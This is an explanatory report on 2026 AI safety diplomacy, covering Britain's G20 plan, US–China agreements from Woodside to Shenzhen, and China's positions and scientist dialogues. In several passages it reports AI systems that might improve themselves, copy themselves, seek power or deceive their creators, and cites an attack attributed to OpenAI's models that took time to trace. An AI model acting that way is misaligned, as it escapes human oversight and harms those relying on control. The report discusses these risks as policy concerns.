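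Britain's plan has a more definite timetable. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham said he would use the 2027 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he had phoned Amodei and Hassabis two days earlier to ask what they were seeing in their research, and planned to speak to Altman. Burnham warned that AI was approaching the point where it could improve itself without human direction.

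Burnham wants agreement on four guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. And AI should be used for good purposes such as medicine and kept from people who would misuse it. None of these guardrails would limit how fast AI develops. That may help Britain get American support, though Burnham's warning about AI that builds itself seems to imply that a limit is needed.

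The G20 has the advantage of including both the United States and China, but it works by consensus, so either can block an agreement. Britain's AI Security Institute is to publish details of proposed standards before the Miami summit in mid-December, and UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records the government's promise to set out its full G20 priorities afterward.

### What other states can do

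France and Britain can convene meetings. The Security Council meeting brought Altman and Amodei before American and Chinese officials on the same day, which neither Washington nor Beijing had arranged. Governments will find it harder to claim that nobody warned them, but the briefing does not oblige them to act.

The European Union can do more, because AI companies would have to obey its rules or give up a market of about 450 million people. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. But the law deals with models that companies put on the European market. These duties might never apply to a lab that uses a model internally to build the next one, which is the case that most worries Amodei and Burnham.

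Extra money from other governments would probably help most if it were spent on testing. Britain's latest budget put another £500 million into a package that covers frontier testing, cyber defenses and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. Burnham has also offered the AI Security Institute's expertise to other countries. Even without a treaty, governments could use good tests to decide which weaknesses to fix first. Washington and Beijing could also use them as a measure that neither invented. But the institute still depends on companies to give it access, and tests of American models cannot reassure Washington about Chinese ones.

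Brokering a US–China agreement is harder. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* that Burnham presents Britain as an honest broker. But his UN speech also announced an AI defense partnership with the United States, as Stan (2026) notes in *'Rise to this moment'*, and Beijing may question Britain's neutrality. As foreign secretary in July, Yvette Cooper made a similar case for Britain but accepted that it should expect less from Washington, according to The Next Web's *UK's Cooper warns of an AI 'Hiroshima' and calls for global rules*. India, which has no alliance with either power, got both to endorse a very weak text in February.

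No combination of these governments can order OpenAI or DeepSeek to train its next model more slowly, or send inspectors into American and Chinese data centers uninvited, but they could put pressure on the supply of chips. The Netherlands, which joined the September call, is home to ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. If the Dutch government stopped those exports to everyone, it would eventually slow both the United States and China. So far it has restricted sales to China, largely at Washington's urging, and it is hard to imagine it doing the same to the United States.

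## What have the United States and China agreed on AI?

The United States and China have agreed to keep people in control of any decision to use nuclear weapons, to hold government talks on AI, and to open a direct line for warning each other of serious AI incidents. They have not agreed to slow AI development, and none of their agreements on AI is a treaty. The two governments published separate accounts after each meeting. Some of the most widely discussed results appear in only one government's account, which makes them less reliable than results that appear in both.

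The table covers the leaders' meetings since 2023 and the Geneva talks between officials.

| Meeting | In both governments' accounts | On one government's word |
|---|---|---|
| Woodside, November 2023 | Government talks on AI | |
| Geneva, May 2024 | An exchange of views on AI risks | Complaints about the other side |
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control over the use of nuclear weapons | |
| Busan, October 2025 | Nothing on AI | China: AI is a promising field for cooperation |
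| Beijing, May 2026 | Nothing on AI | China: agreement to hold government talks |
| Washington, September 2026 | An AI dialogue and an incident channel | US: both sides will say "super intelligence" |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | No known agreement on AI | US: humans must be involved in major military operations |

### Biden and Xi

Biden and Xi met on 15 November 2023 in Woodside, near San Francisco. According to the White House readout, they affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI "through U.S.-China government talks". The Chinese readout also listed a government dialogue on AI among the results. Press reports before the summit had predicted a pledge to keep AI out of autonomous weapons and the control of nuclear weapons, but neither government announced one.

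The talks took place in Geneva six months later, on 14 May 2024. Officials from the White House and the State Department met a delegation led by China's foreign ministry. The Americans had said in advance that they did not expect joint results and would not bargain over their technology restrictions. Afterward, the Americans said they had raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese said they had protested against American restrictions on China's AI industry. Both sides called the talks constructive. They issued no joint statement, and there is no public record of a second round before Biden left office.

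The most concrete result of Biden's presidency came in Lima on 16 November 2024, when he and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They added that their countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. Both governments published the nuclear statement. Washington had been seeking it since at least May 2024, when a State Department official publicly urged China and Russia to match a promise that the United States, Britain and France had already made.

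The Lima statement covers the decision to use nuclear weapons, but not the systems that inform it. A leader who ordered a launch because an AI system wrongly reported incoming missiles would still count as a human in control. Biden and Xi did not define control or provide a way to check that either country was keeping its word. But neither government has much reason to let a machine start a nuclear war, so each could make the promise without trusting the other. A promise to slow AI development is much harder to make, because a country that keeps it may fall behind if the other cheats.

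In 2024 the two countries also co-sponsored each other's resolutions on AI at the UN General Assembly. The resolutions dealt with civilian uses and were not binding.

### Busan and Beijing

Trump and Xi held their first meeting of Trump's second term on 30 October 2025 in Busan, South Korea. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) covers soybeans, rare earths, fentanyl and an end to Chinese retaliation against American chip companies, but not AI. In China's account, Xi named AI as one of several fields with good prospects for cooperation, along with fighting telecom fraud and infectious disease. The record shows no American reply to this invitation.

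Chinese and American accounts of the Beijing summit of 13 to 15 May 2026 differ on AI. China's foreign ministry said on 19 May that the two countries had agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, from the research center CISS at Tsinghua University in Beijing, also describes an agreement between the two heads of state. But the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) does not mention AI. It lists 200 Boeing aircraft, at least $17 billion a year in farm purchases, and new boards to manage trade and investment.

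Stan (2026) reports in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that the two sides discussed working together on shared safety standards but signed nothing, and that the US trade representative said controls on chip exports never came up. In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) also traced the planned AI talks to the May summit. So Trump and Xi probably did agree to talks, and the White House left this out of a fact sheet addressed to "American Workers, Farmers, and Industry".

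Specialists disagreed about how much the agreement was worth. Researchers at Fudan University thought the summit had helped bring AI into "a more pragmatic framework for bilateral strategic dialogue" and called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising. *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum from DigiChina at Stanford University, described the promise of the new channels as uncertain. There was good reason for doubt, since the Geneva talks had also begun with an agreement between presidents and stopped after one meeting.

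### Why China called September's talks the first

By 21 July the United States and China were planning AI talks for September, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leading the American side. These would be the first official AI talks between the two countries under Trump, according to Quartz (2026), which relayed a Reuters report based on five anonymous sources. The two governments still had to settle the dates, participants and agenda.

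The talks took place in New York on Sunday, 20 September, four days before Xi came to the White House. Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side, and Bessent brought the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer. They mostly discussed trade. The official Chinese report, in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), contains one sentence on AI and does not describe what the two sides said about it.

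On 24 September China's commerce ministry called the New York exchange the two countries' first dialogue on AI "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. The ministry was counting only AI talks held within that series of trade negotiations, and the New York exchange was part of the eighth round. The Geneva talks, more than two years earlier, had been held by diplomats and security officials. But on 21 September, the day after the New York talks, Euronews' *US and China to seek 'AI dialogue' to communicate shared concerns* (2026) presented the dialogue as something the two countries were still seeking.

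The change of negotiators matters more than the numbering. In Geneva each side could complain about the other's policies, but neither delegation had much to offer in exchange for concessions. Bessent and He Lifeng bargain over tariffs and farm purchases worth tens of billions of dollars, and they report to leaders who clearly care about the outcome. That makes them more likely to reach a deal, but it also ties AI safety to the trade relationship, so a quarrel over tariffs could interrupt the AI talks even if both governments still wanted them. Neither man is an AI specialist, so other people would need to work out any agreement on how to test models.

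### The White House summit and the late-night fact sheet

Xi's state visit lasted from 23 to 25 September. On the morning of their White House meeting, Trump assured the public that he would leave AI "exactly where it is". Late on Friday, the day after the meeting, the White House released a fact sheet announcing the SI Dialogue and the incident channel. China published its own list of results on Saturday. The two documents' passages on AI, quoted together in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical.

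| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| **Name** | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| **Purpose** | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| **Next exchange** | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| **Channel** | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |

Negotiators must have agreed on most of this wording together, which makes this the best-documented agreement on AI that the two governments have reached. The two texts differ most in what they call the technology. The White House said both sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence", according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The Chinese government didn't use the term anywhere in its English list. Trump's officials use it for all AI, so the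 two texts should cover the same incidents. But a reader who takes "super intelligence" in its older sense of AI far beyond human ability could think the American text covers only systems that don't exist yet.

Both governments promised only to "exchange views" in the dialogue, which does not oblige them to agree on anything. They did not mention testing, limits on development or biological weapons in these passages. They also did not define an incident or specify what one side must tell the other, though at the New York talks the Americans had proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

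Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists AI seventh of eight results. The list also includes a memorandum on crisis communication, which the two militaries will conclude as soon as possible. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) concluded that the summit had produced no major breakthroughs, but analysts CBS consulted thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

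### What the two governments said next

Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said on 28 September that China was willing to stay in touch with the United States through the AI dialogue and other channels, and repeated that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua. The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026) reports that the ministry called talks with Washington an "important pathway" for advancing AI. Guo also linked the talks to the "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability" that Xi had been promoting since May, so the dialogue has diplomatic value for Beijing even if it does little for AI safety.

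Trump sounded much less interested the next day, when he said working with Xi on governing AI would hurt American companies. He said the United States was ahead of every other country and that he wanted "to keep it that way", KSL reported. He confirmed that he and Xi had discussed AI the week before, and said the United States already worked with Xi's government "in so many ways".

Trump's remark does not necessarily contradict the agreement his White House had announced four days earlier. Two countries can warn each other about a runaway AI agent without governing AI together, and a warning does not slow either country's companies. Stan reports that Kratsios repeated the distinction he had drawn at the UN between dialogue and global governance. But Trump's remark is hard to reconcile with anything like Altman's proposal of common rules for both countries.

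### Human control at Shenzhen

Bessent gave the fullest American description of the dialogue in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November. He said it should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). These expectations went well beyond the September texts. Exchanging testing methods could help the two countries agree later on which models are dangerous. But Bessent was only describing what he expected, and he warned against illusions about the two countries' differences.

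Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's security risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". Xinhua also reported that Trump called for more cooperation in "farm products, energy and super intelligence".

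Xi was talking about a danger close to the labs' concern about loss of control, though he did not mention the pace of development. Trump seems to have been talking about an opportunity, but his sentence is so general that it could refer to safety, business or both. Nothing in it signaled new interest in global rules. His government had opposed such rules at the UN in September and had also asked the G20 not to govern AI. The Chinese account does not describe Trump as accepting any rule, bilateral or global.

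The next day, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He also said that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, includes all of these remarks but does not mention a joint text.

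Xinhua's account of the meeting does not mention military AI either. Xi's remark about human control is compatible with what Bessent said, but it covers AI in general and is something Xi urged, not something the two men agreed on. The claim that they agreed on military AI therefore depends on Bessent's account. He may well be right, since he had just come back from Shenzhen with Trump, and leaders often reach unpublished understandings. But nobody outside the two governments can tell exactly what Xi accepted.

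Bessent described two promises that would limit the militaries differently. If humans must be involved in "any" military decision, a drone could not choose and attack a target by itself. If the promise covers only the start of major operations, a general could approve an offensive and leave thousands of later decisions to machines. Both militaries could easily accept this narrower promise, but it would leave most of the debate over autonomous weapons unresolved. It would also fit better with the Trump administration's refusal to promise Anthropic that the military would not use Claude in such weapons.

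Even the narrower promise would go further than the Lima statement. It would cover the use of nuclear weapons, which is certainly a major military operation, and also large conventional attacks. But Biden and Xi both published what they had agreed in Lima. If Trump and Xi want other governments to rely on the Shenzhen understanding, they could do the same when they meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

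The two governments have also not announced "minimum guardrails" under that name. The phrase does not appear in their September passages on AI or in China's account of Shenzhen, so it is not agreed wording, though it may fairly describe what some officials want.

It is also unclear whether the SI Dialogue has formally met. Both governments called the meeting due in November the "next" exchange, which implies that they counted the New York talks as the first. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, and the two presidents did discuss AI there. If that conversation counts, the governments kept to their timetable. But most people would expect a dialogue to be a separate session with its own delegations and agenda. As of 6 December neither government seems to have announced one, though officials may have met privately.

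### How much credit do the lab leaders deserve?

Plans for the dialogue predate the lab leaders' September appeals. By China's account, Trump and Xi agreed to it in May. Reuters reported the plans for September talks a week before the frontier labs' employees published *Pacing the Frontier* and nearly two months before Altman and Amodei made their best-known appeals. The idea of government talks on AI dates back to Biden and Xi's meeting at Woodside.

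The case that the company leaders had influence is stronger for the incident channel. Bessent worked on it in New York eight days after Amodei published his essay, when the labs' warnings were dominating the news. But he had proposed it before Altman and Amodei asked the Security Council for shared warnings on 23 September, so their speeches cannot have given him the idea. The two men could have raised it with officials in private earlier. They may also have made it easier for Bessent to get approval for a modest safety measure from a president who was calling the danger a hoax.

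Governments have their own reasons to want such a channel. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese network by accident, Beijing could mistake it for an attack by the US government, and Washington could make the same mistake about a Chinese company's agents. Both governments could want to prevent that even if they don't care about human extinction or believe what Altman says. Bessent's stated aim of preventing a misunderstanding fits this motive.

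Washington and Beijing also had motives largely unrelated to safety. Asia Times (2026) reported that intellectual property protection was expected to be near the top of the September agenda. Chinese state media and commentators thought the Trump administration wanted talks because it feared that China was getting ahead, especially after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at a conference in Shanghai in July. These commentators had an obvious interest in making Washington look worried, and Trump insisted that the United States was ahead. Still, both governments were trying to steady a relationship that also included tariffs, rare earths and Taiwan, and an AI dialogue was easy to add.

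The content of the agreements is further evidence that the labs did not play a large role. Altman wanted common rules that both countries would have to meet, and Amodei wanted at least a promise not to use AI to develop biological weapons. The published texts contain neither. Bessent's plan to exchange testing methods comes closest, since Altman had said he would welcome shared standards and testing even without a larger deal. But Stan reports that Trump's and Xi's delegations had already discussed shared safety standards in May.

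Access to the summits doesn't show much about who influenced the result either. Altman was expected at Trump's dinner for Xi in September, but so were Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Tim Cook of Apple. Huang had also been in Beijing in May, so he had at least as much access as Altman and Amodei, and he opposed the slowdown they wanted.

The behavior of the labs' models probably had more effect than their leaders' appeals. Anthropic revealed what Claude Mythos could do a month before Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing, and OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack about two months before the New York talks. Officials who had dismissed loss of control as science fiction then had an actual case to consider. That would be a good reason to want a warning line, whether or not the company's chief executive asked for one. But no official has publicly said that either disclosure led to the talks, so this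 is an inference from the timing.

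## What does China want, and what unofficial channels reach its leaders?

China's government wants AI to develop quickly under state supervision and to spread to poorer countries, with global rules negotiated through the UN. It accepts that people could lose control of AI, but no Chinese leader has publicly proposed slowing development to prevent that. Chinese and Western scientists have discussed the danger together since 2023, and a few of them have links to senior officials. Some official texts contain similar ideas, but there is little evidence that the scientists' ideas influenced anything Trump and Xi agreed.

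### Human control without a slowdown

In his speech to the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July, Xi (2026, *Full text*) called for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response to ensure that AI is "always under human control". He compared AI to a horse that should gallop "with both speed and stability". He also opposed "overstretching the national security concept", a common Chinese complaint about American technology restrictions.

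Amodei's essay warned that a Chinese lead in AI "would pose grave danger" to the world and asked Washington to keep advanced chips from China (Castillo and Chan, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*, 2026). After it appeared, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said on 14 September that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance (Xinhua, *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance*, 2026). Guo did not deny that AI is dangerous, so his statement is compatible with what Xi had said in July. Beijing could reject the essay's argument and still worry about AI. The head of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, had recently called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks.

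Xi and Amodei disagree mainly about the remedy. Amodei thinks development has to slow down because researchers need more time to learn how to control AI. Xi treats control as a job that regulators and engineers can do while development continues. His approach could work if they can spot a dangerous system early enough to stop it. OpenAI's delay in tracing the Hugging Face attack to its own models suggests they might not be able to, and Chinese officials have not publicly explained why their monitors would do better.

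"Human control" can also mean different things. Chinese regulators worry both about chatbots that criticize the Communist Party and about agents that might copy themselves onto other computers. A government can firmly control its AI companies even if those companies have poor control over their models.

At the White House on 24 September, Xi told Trump that the two countries should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026). That morning, Trump had claimed that China, like him, wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". He was partly right, because Xi did not ask for a limit on speed, but Xi did want safeguards, as The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) emphasizes. According to the Chinese readout, Trump agreed that AI "concerns the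 future of humanity" and that the two countries should cooperate more on it. Stan (2026), in *'Always under human control'*, notes that the White House had not published its own readout by the next morning.

### The action plan and the new organization

Premier Li Qiang presented China's Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, three days after Trump published an AI plan aimed at American dominance. Most of the Chinese plan's 13 points concern development, including data, computing infrastructure, open-source software and help for poorer countries. In the section on safety, China proposes testing AI for risks, sharing information about threats and preparing for emergencies. The plan does not define a capability level at which developers should stop, and it sets no deadlines.

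Li also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed its founding agreement for China on 16 July 2026, with Guterres at the ceremony, as Stan (2026) reports in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*. The 29 signatories are China, 12 other Asian countries, 10 African countries and six others, including Brazil, Cuba and Russia, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Roytburg points out that no major Western democracy joined.

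Xi presented WAICO the next day as an answer to "the call of the Global South". He promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training programs and seminars over five years. China will also build cooperation centers with six regional groups, including the African Union, and give 30 countries access to an AI system that warns of dangerous weather. These would be useful to poor countries, but they would not help anyone control a frontier model. China is also the only WAICO member with labs close to the frontier, so the organization could not coordinate a slowdown among rival developers.

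### Rules at home

China regulates AI more strictly than the United States does, at least when companies offer it to the public. Under rules that took effect in August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before it opens a chatbot that could influence public opinion. Baidu, a leading AI company, unveiled its chatbot Ernie in March 2023 but had to wait for regulators' approval before opening it to everyone at the end of August. China therefore already has a version of the "prior approval" that Altman told the Senate would be disastrous.

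But regulators designed the tests mainly to catch other problems. Technical guidance from February 2024 lists 31 risks, most involving banned political content, discrimination, and violations of privacy or commercial rights. The 2023 rules also exempt models that a company does not offer to the public. A Chinese lab could therefore use an unreleased model to build the next one without going through this process, the scenario that worries Amodei most.

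Later official documents treated loss of control as a more serious risk. In September 2024 a government standards committee published an AI Safety Governance Framework, which warned that future AI might acquire resources on its own, copy itself, seek power and try to seize control from people. A second version, published a year later, made preventing loss of control one of its principles. Both versions are guidance, so companies can depart from them without breaking the law.

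In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent, voluntarily promised to set up safety teams, test their models by trying to make them misbehave, and be more open about how they manage risk. Those promises resemble the ones American companies made to Biden in July 2023, and in neither case did any company say what test result would make it stop. Zhipu AI had already gone further at the Seoul summit, where it accepted the pledge not to develop a model whose risks it could not reduce enough.

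China also has a counterpart to the British and American safety institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association, which first appeared in public around the Paris summit in February 2025. It links existing universities and laboratories, so American and British testers have someone to talk to in China, but no single agency that can promise them access to a Chinese company's models.

### Sincere concern or a bid for influence?

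The best evidence that China's leaders are sincere about AI safety is what they tell their own officials. In April 2025, Xi told the Politburo, the roughly two dozen people at the top of the Communist Party, that AI brings unprecedented risks as well as opportunities. He asked for technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response, and used almost the same words in Shanghai 15 months later. He had spoken to the Politburo about keeping AI safe and controllable as early as 2018. The party also has an obvious interest in AI safety, since it does not tolerate rival centers of power and would be unlikely to welcome an AI system that nobody can control.

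Roytburg reads China's position more as diplomacy. On this view, talk of human control lets Beijing pose as the responsible power while Trump rejects guardrails, and WAICO builds a coalition around sharing AI instead of leaving it to a few American companies. China's offer matches what many governments want. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes consultations for one of 2026's international meetings, in which governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first.

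Roytburg also noticed that Xi's remark at the White House about human control closely resembled what speakers had told the Security Council the day before. Xi need not have borrowed the phrase from them, since he had used it in July, and it appears in the Global AI Governance Initiative he launched in October 2023 and in ethical norms a Chinese government committee published in 2021.

China also has commercial aims. On 27 July 2026 its commerce ministry accused the United States of "AI hegemony" for threatening to punish Chinese companies over distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. In the same statement, the ministry asked for more dialogue on AI, as Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to stop threatening sanctions against Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports. It also boasted that some Chinese models had reached leading levels. In Shenzhen in November, Xi asked Asia-Pacific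 economies to coordinate more on AI and praised the large number of new Chinese models, according to Stan's *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump* (2026).

Both readings are probably right, because the same policies serve both purposes. A regulator who can stop a runaway model can also stop a politically awkward one, and a country that writes the world's safety standards gains influence even if it believes in them. A sacrifice for safety would be hard to explain as public relations. For example, Beijing could hold back one of its leading labs over the risk of losing control of AI, or let outsiders test an unreleased Chinese model. It does not seem to have done either. American labs had done a little more by December, since Anthropic had delayed its next model, but the US government had not made a comparable sacrifice.

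### Who can speak to Xi about AI?

Xi met Chinese business leaders in Beijing on 17 February 2025, three weeks after DeepSeek's success shook American markets. The audience included DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, Jack Ma of Alibaba and Pony Ma of Tencent. Official reports named six executives who spoke, including Ren Zhengfei of Huawei and Wang Xingxing of the robot maker Unitree, but not Liang. Xi mainly wanted to reassure private companies that the government supported them. The public accounts do not mention a discussion of AI safety, although the heads of several AI developers attended.

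Scientists have had a better opportunity to discuss it. When the Politburo studied AI that April, Zheng Nanning, a computer scientist at Xi'an Jiaotong University, gave the lecture. Andrew Yao, a Tsinghua University computer scientist who won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, exchanged letters with Xi in 2024. Yao is also a founder of the main scientific dialogue with the West on AI safety. But in his published reply, Xi praised Yao's teaching and encouraged him to train more talent. The exchange shows that a scientist worried about AI can get a letter to Xi, but not that they discussed the worry.

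American executives have come close to Xi twice in 2026. The White House planned to take 16 executives to Beijing in May. That count excludes Chuck Robbins of Cisco, who could not go, though CGTN (2026) still listed him as a delegate. Jensen Huang joined at the last minute, when Air Force One stopped in Alaska. UPI's *U.S. business leaders to travel with Trump for China trip* lists the other companies, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are not among them. Musk went and Meta sent an executive, but most of the delegation came from banks, manufacturers and chip companies, whose main business in Beijing was trade.

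More AI leaders were on the guest list for Trump's dinner for Xi on 24 September. ABC News' *Who was invited to China state dinner* (2026) reproduces the White House's list, which includes Altman, Brockman, Musk, Zuckerberg, Pichai, Nadella and Huang. The Star's *Xi-Trump summit drew Chinese CEOs* (2026) counts 134 guests, only 19 of them from the Chinese side. The White House list has the same 19: Xi, his wife, 16 officials and aides, and the ambassador's wife. Altman therefore had no Chinese lab leader to talk to there. CNA's *What corporate China's absence from Trump-Xi state banquet says* (2026) reports that Xi brought his top economic officials to Washington and left business leaders at home.

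Some of those officials have more influence on AI policy than a chief executive would. They included He Lifeng, who had just led the Chinese side of the AI dialogue in New York; Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff; and Zheng Shanjie, who runs the government's main economic planning agency. Persuading one of them would probably help an American who wanted to influence Xi's view of AI. But a guest list doesn't show who sat next to whom, and nobody has publicly described a conversation about loss of control at either event. Huang, who attended both, resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November.

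### The scientists' dialogues

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together senior scientists from China and the West. Yao started them with Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a Tsinghua scientist and former president of Baidu. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists four meetings from 2023 to 2025, each of which produced a statement.

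At the first meeting, near Oxford in October 2023, the scientists asked governments to register models above a certain level of capability and asked companies to spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety. In Beijing in March 2024, they agreed on red lines that no AI system should cross. According to Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, the scientists agreed that developers should not build systems that can copy or improve themselves on their own, seek power, or deceive their creators. They also wanted to rule out AI that helps people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out serious cyberattacks.

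In Venice that September, they discussed how governments might enforce such limits. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) asked countries to prepare for AI emergencies, make developers demonstrate that their systems are safe, and fund independent research on verification. The Noema article also describes a proposed international body through which experts and safety authorities would report incidents and draw up contingency plans. It adds that countries could deny market access to developers that break the standards.

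The fourth meeting took place in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025, and its participants included Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. It dealt with misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. Li Qiang presented China's action plan in the same city the day after the meeting ended. The timing may have helped the scientists get attention, but Chinese officials must have written most of the 13-point plan well before then.

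The statements became more practical with each of the first three meetings. Altman's proposals of September 2026, in which both countries would apply common tests and watch for cheating, look much like what the scientists asked for in Venice two years earlier. Agreement has been easier among the scientists, who chose to come because they were already worried, so their consensus tells us little about what officials or companies in either country would accept.

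### Kissinger, Geneva and a Beijing conference

Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, had much better access to Xi than any AI scientist. He met Xi in Beijing on 20 July 2023. China's account of the meeting described a general discussion of US–China relations, but people who worked with Kissinger later said he had raised the dangers of AI. In October he and Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, argued in *Foreign Affairs* that Biden and Xi should discuss the subject when they met in November. The two presidents did so at Woodside and agreed to hold government talks on AI.

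Of all the unofficial contacts, Kissinger's is the most directly linked to an official result. But the Biden administration was already interested in AI talks, and Britain had got China to sign the Bletchley Declaration two weeks before Woodside. Kissinger may have made Xi more willing to agree, but neither government has published anything that would confirm it. He died in the same month as the Woodside meeting, and nobody with comparable standing in both capitals has taken up the subject since.

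In January 2024 the *Financial Times* reported that experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere had met privately with Chinese experts in Geneva in July and October 2023, with the knowledge of the US and Chinese governments. A private mediation firm, the Shaikh Group, organized the meetings. The Chinese participants came from Tsinghua and other state-backed institutions, not from the big Chinese AI companies. The two sides discussed technical risks and possible safety standards but did not publish an agreement.

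In June 2023 Altman spoke by video at a conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a state-backed laboratory, and was interviewed by its chairman, Zhang Hongjiang. The next year BAAI helped hold the meeting at which the scientists agreed on their red lines. In March 2025 the US Commerce Department put BAAI, one of the main hosts of the scientific talks, on its export blacklist. The list already included Zhipu, the first Chinese company to sign the Seoul commitments. Americans can still talk to people at a blacklisted laboratory, but a company that needs the US government's goodwill has good reason to avoid it.

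### Musk's proposal

In September 2026 Musk proposed that the top American and Chinese companies evaluate one another's models before releasing them. *Musk calls for cooperation between US, China AI labs* (Ruberry 2026) reports his proposal and experts' doubts that Trump and Xi would reach a sweeping deal. Companies could start Musk's plan without a treaty. Rivals can cooperate in this way, as OpenAI and Anthropic did when they tested each other's public models in 2025.

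It would be harder for American and Chinese labs to test each other's models. American labs can already download many Chinese models after release and test them freely, while Chinese labs can reach the best American models only through services that the American companies control. Chinese testers would therefore gain more access from the exchange. They would also need to ask the American models many questions, which is how distillation works, and Washington was already accusing Chinese companies of distillation. Limiting the number and type of questions could reduce this risk but would also weaken the tests. Models that a lab never releases would not be tested unless the companies agreed to include them.

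Musk had tried to influence Beijing before. After visiting China in mid-2023, he said he had warned senior officials that a superintelligence could run the country in place of the Communist Party, a shrewd argument for that audience. He also predicted that China would start regulating AI. But China had already published draft rules on generative AI in April, before his trip, so he cannot have prompted them.

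### How far can the ideas be traced?

If the scientists influenced governments, their wording should appear first in their own statements and later in official ones, but in most cases it does not.

| Idea | Scientists' statements | Official texts |
|---|---|---|
| Human control of AI | Shanghai, 2025 | Chinese ethical norms, 2021; Xi's speeches |
| AI that copies itself or deceives people | Beijing, March 2024 | Chinese technical guidance, February 2024; no US–China text |
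| Human control of nuclear weapons | Not a red line | Lima, November 2024 |
| Preparing for and reporting incidents | Venice, September 2024 | US–China incident channel, September 2026 |
| Independent verification | Venice, September 2024 | No US–China text |

The scientists' red lines may not have prompted China's later warnings about similar risks. Chinese officials had already included a short warning about AI that might deceive people or copy itself in technical guidance of February 2024, about ten days before the scientists met in Beijing. The Chinese framework of September 2024, six months after the meeting, warned about AI that copies itself and seeks power. The officials and the scientists were probably reading the same research. Some of the Chinese participants also advise the government, so they could have made the same points in private earlier. Either way, the Chinese documents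 describe these abilities as risks to manage, whereas the scientists wanted to prohibit them.

The Lima statement has a different origin. Its nuclear promise followed American pressure on China to match what Western governments had already pledged, whereas the scientists' red lines deal with AI that helps people design weapons, not with who decides to launch them. If unofficial talks helped, a more likely candidate is the dialogue on AI and national security that the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua began in 2019, five years before Lima. Led by a retired American general, John Allen, and a former Chinese vice foreign minister, Fu Ying, it included discussions of military AI with people close to both governments. However, no official has credited the dialogue with the wording.

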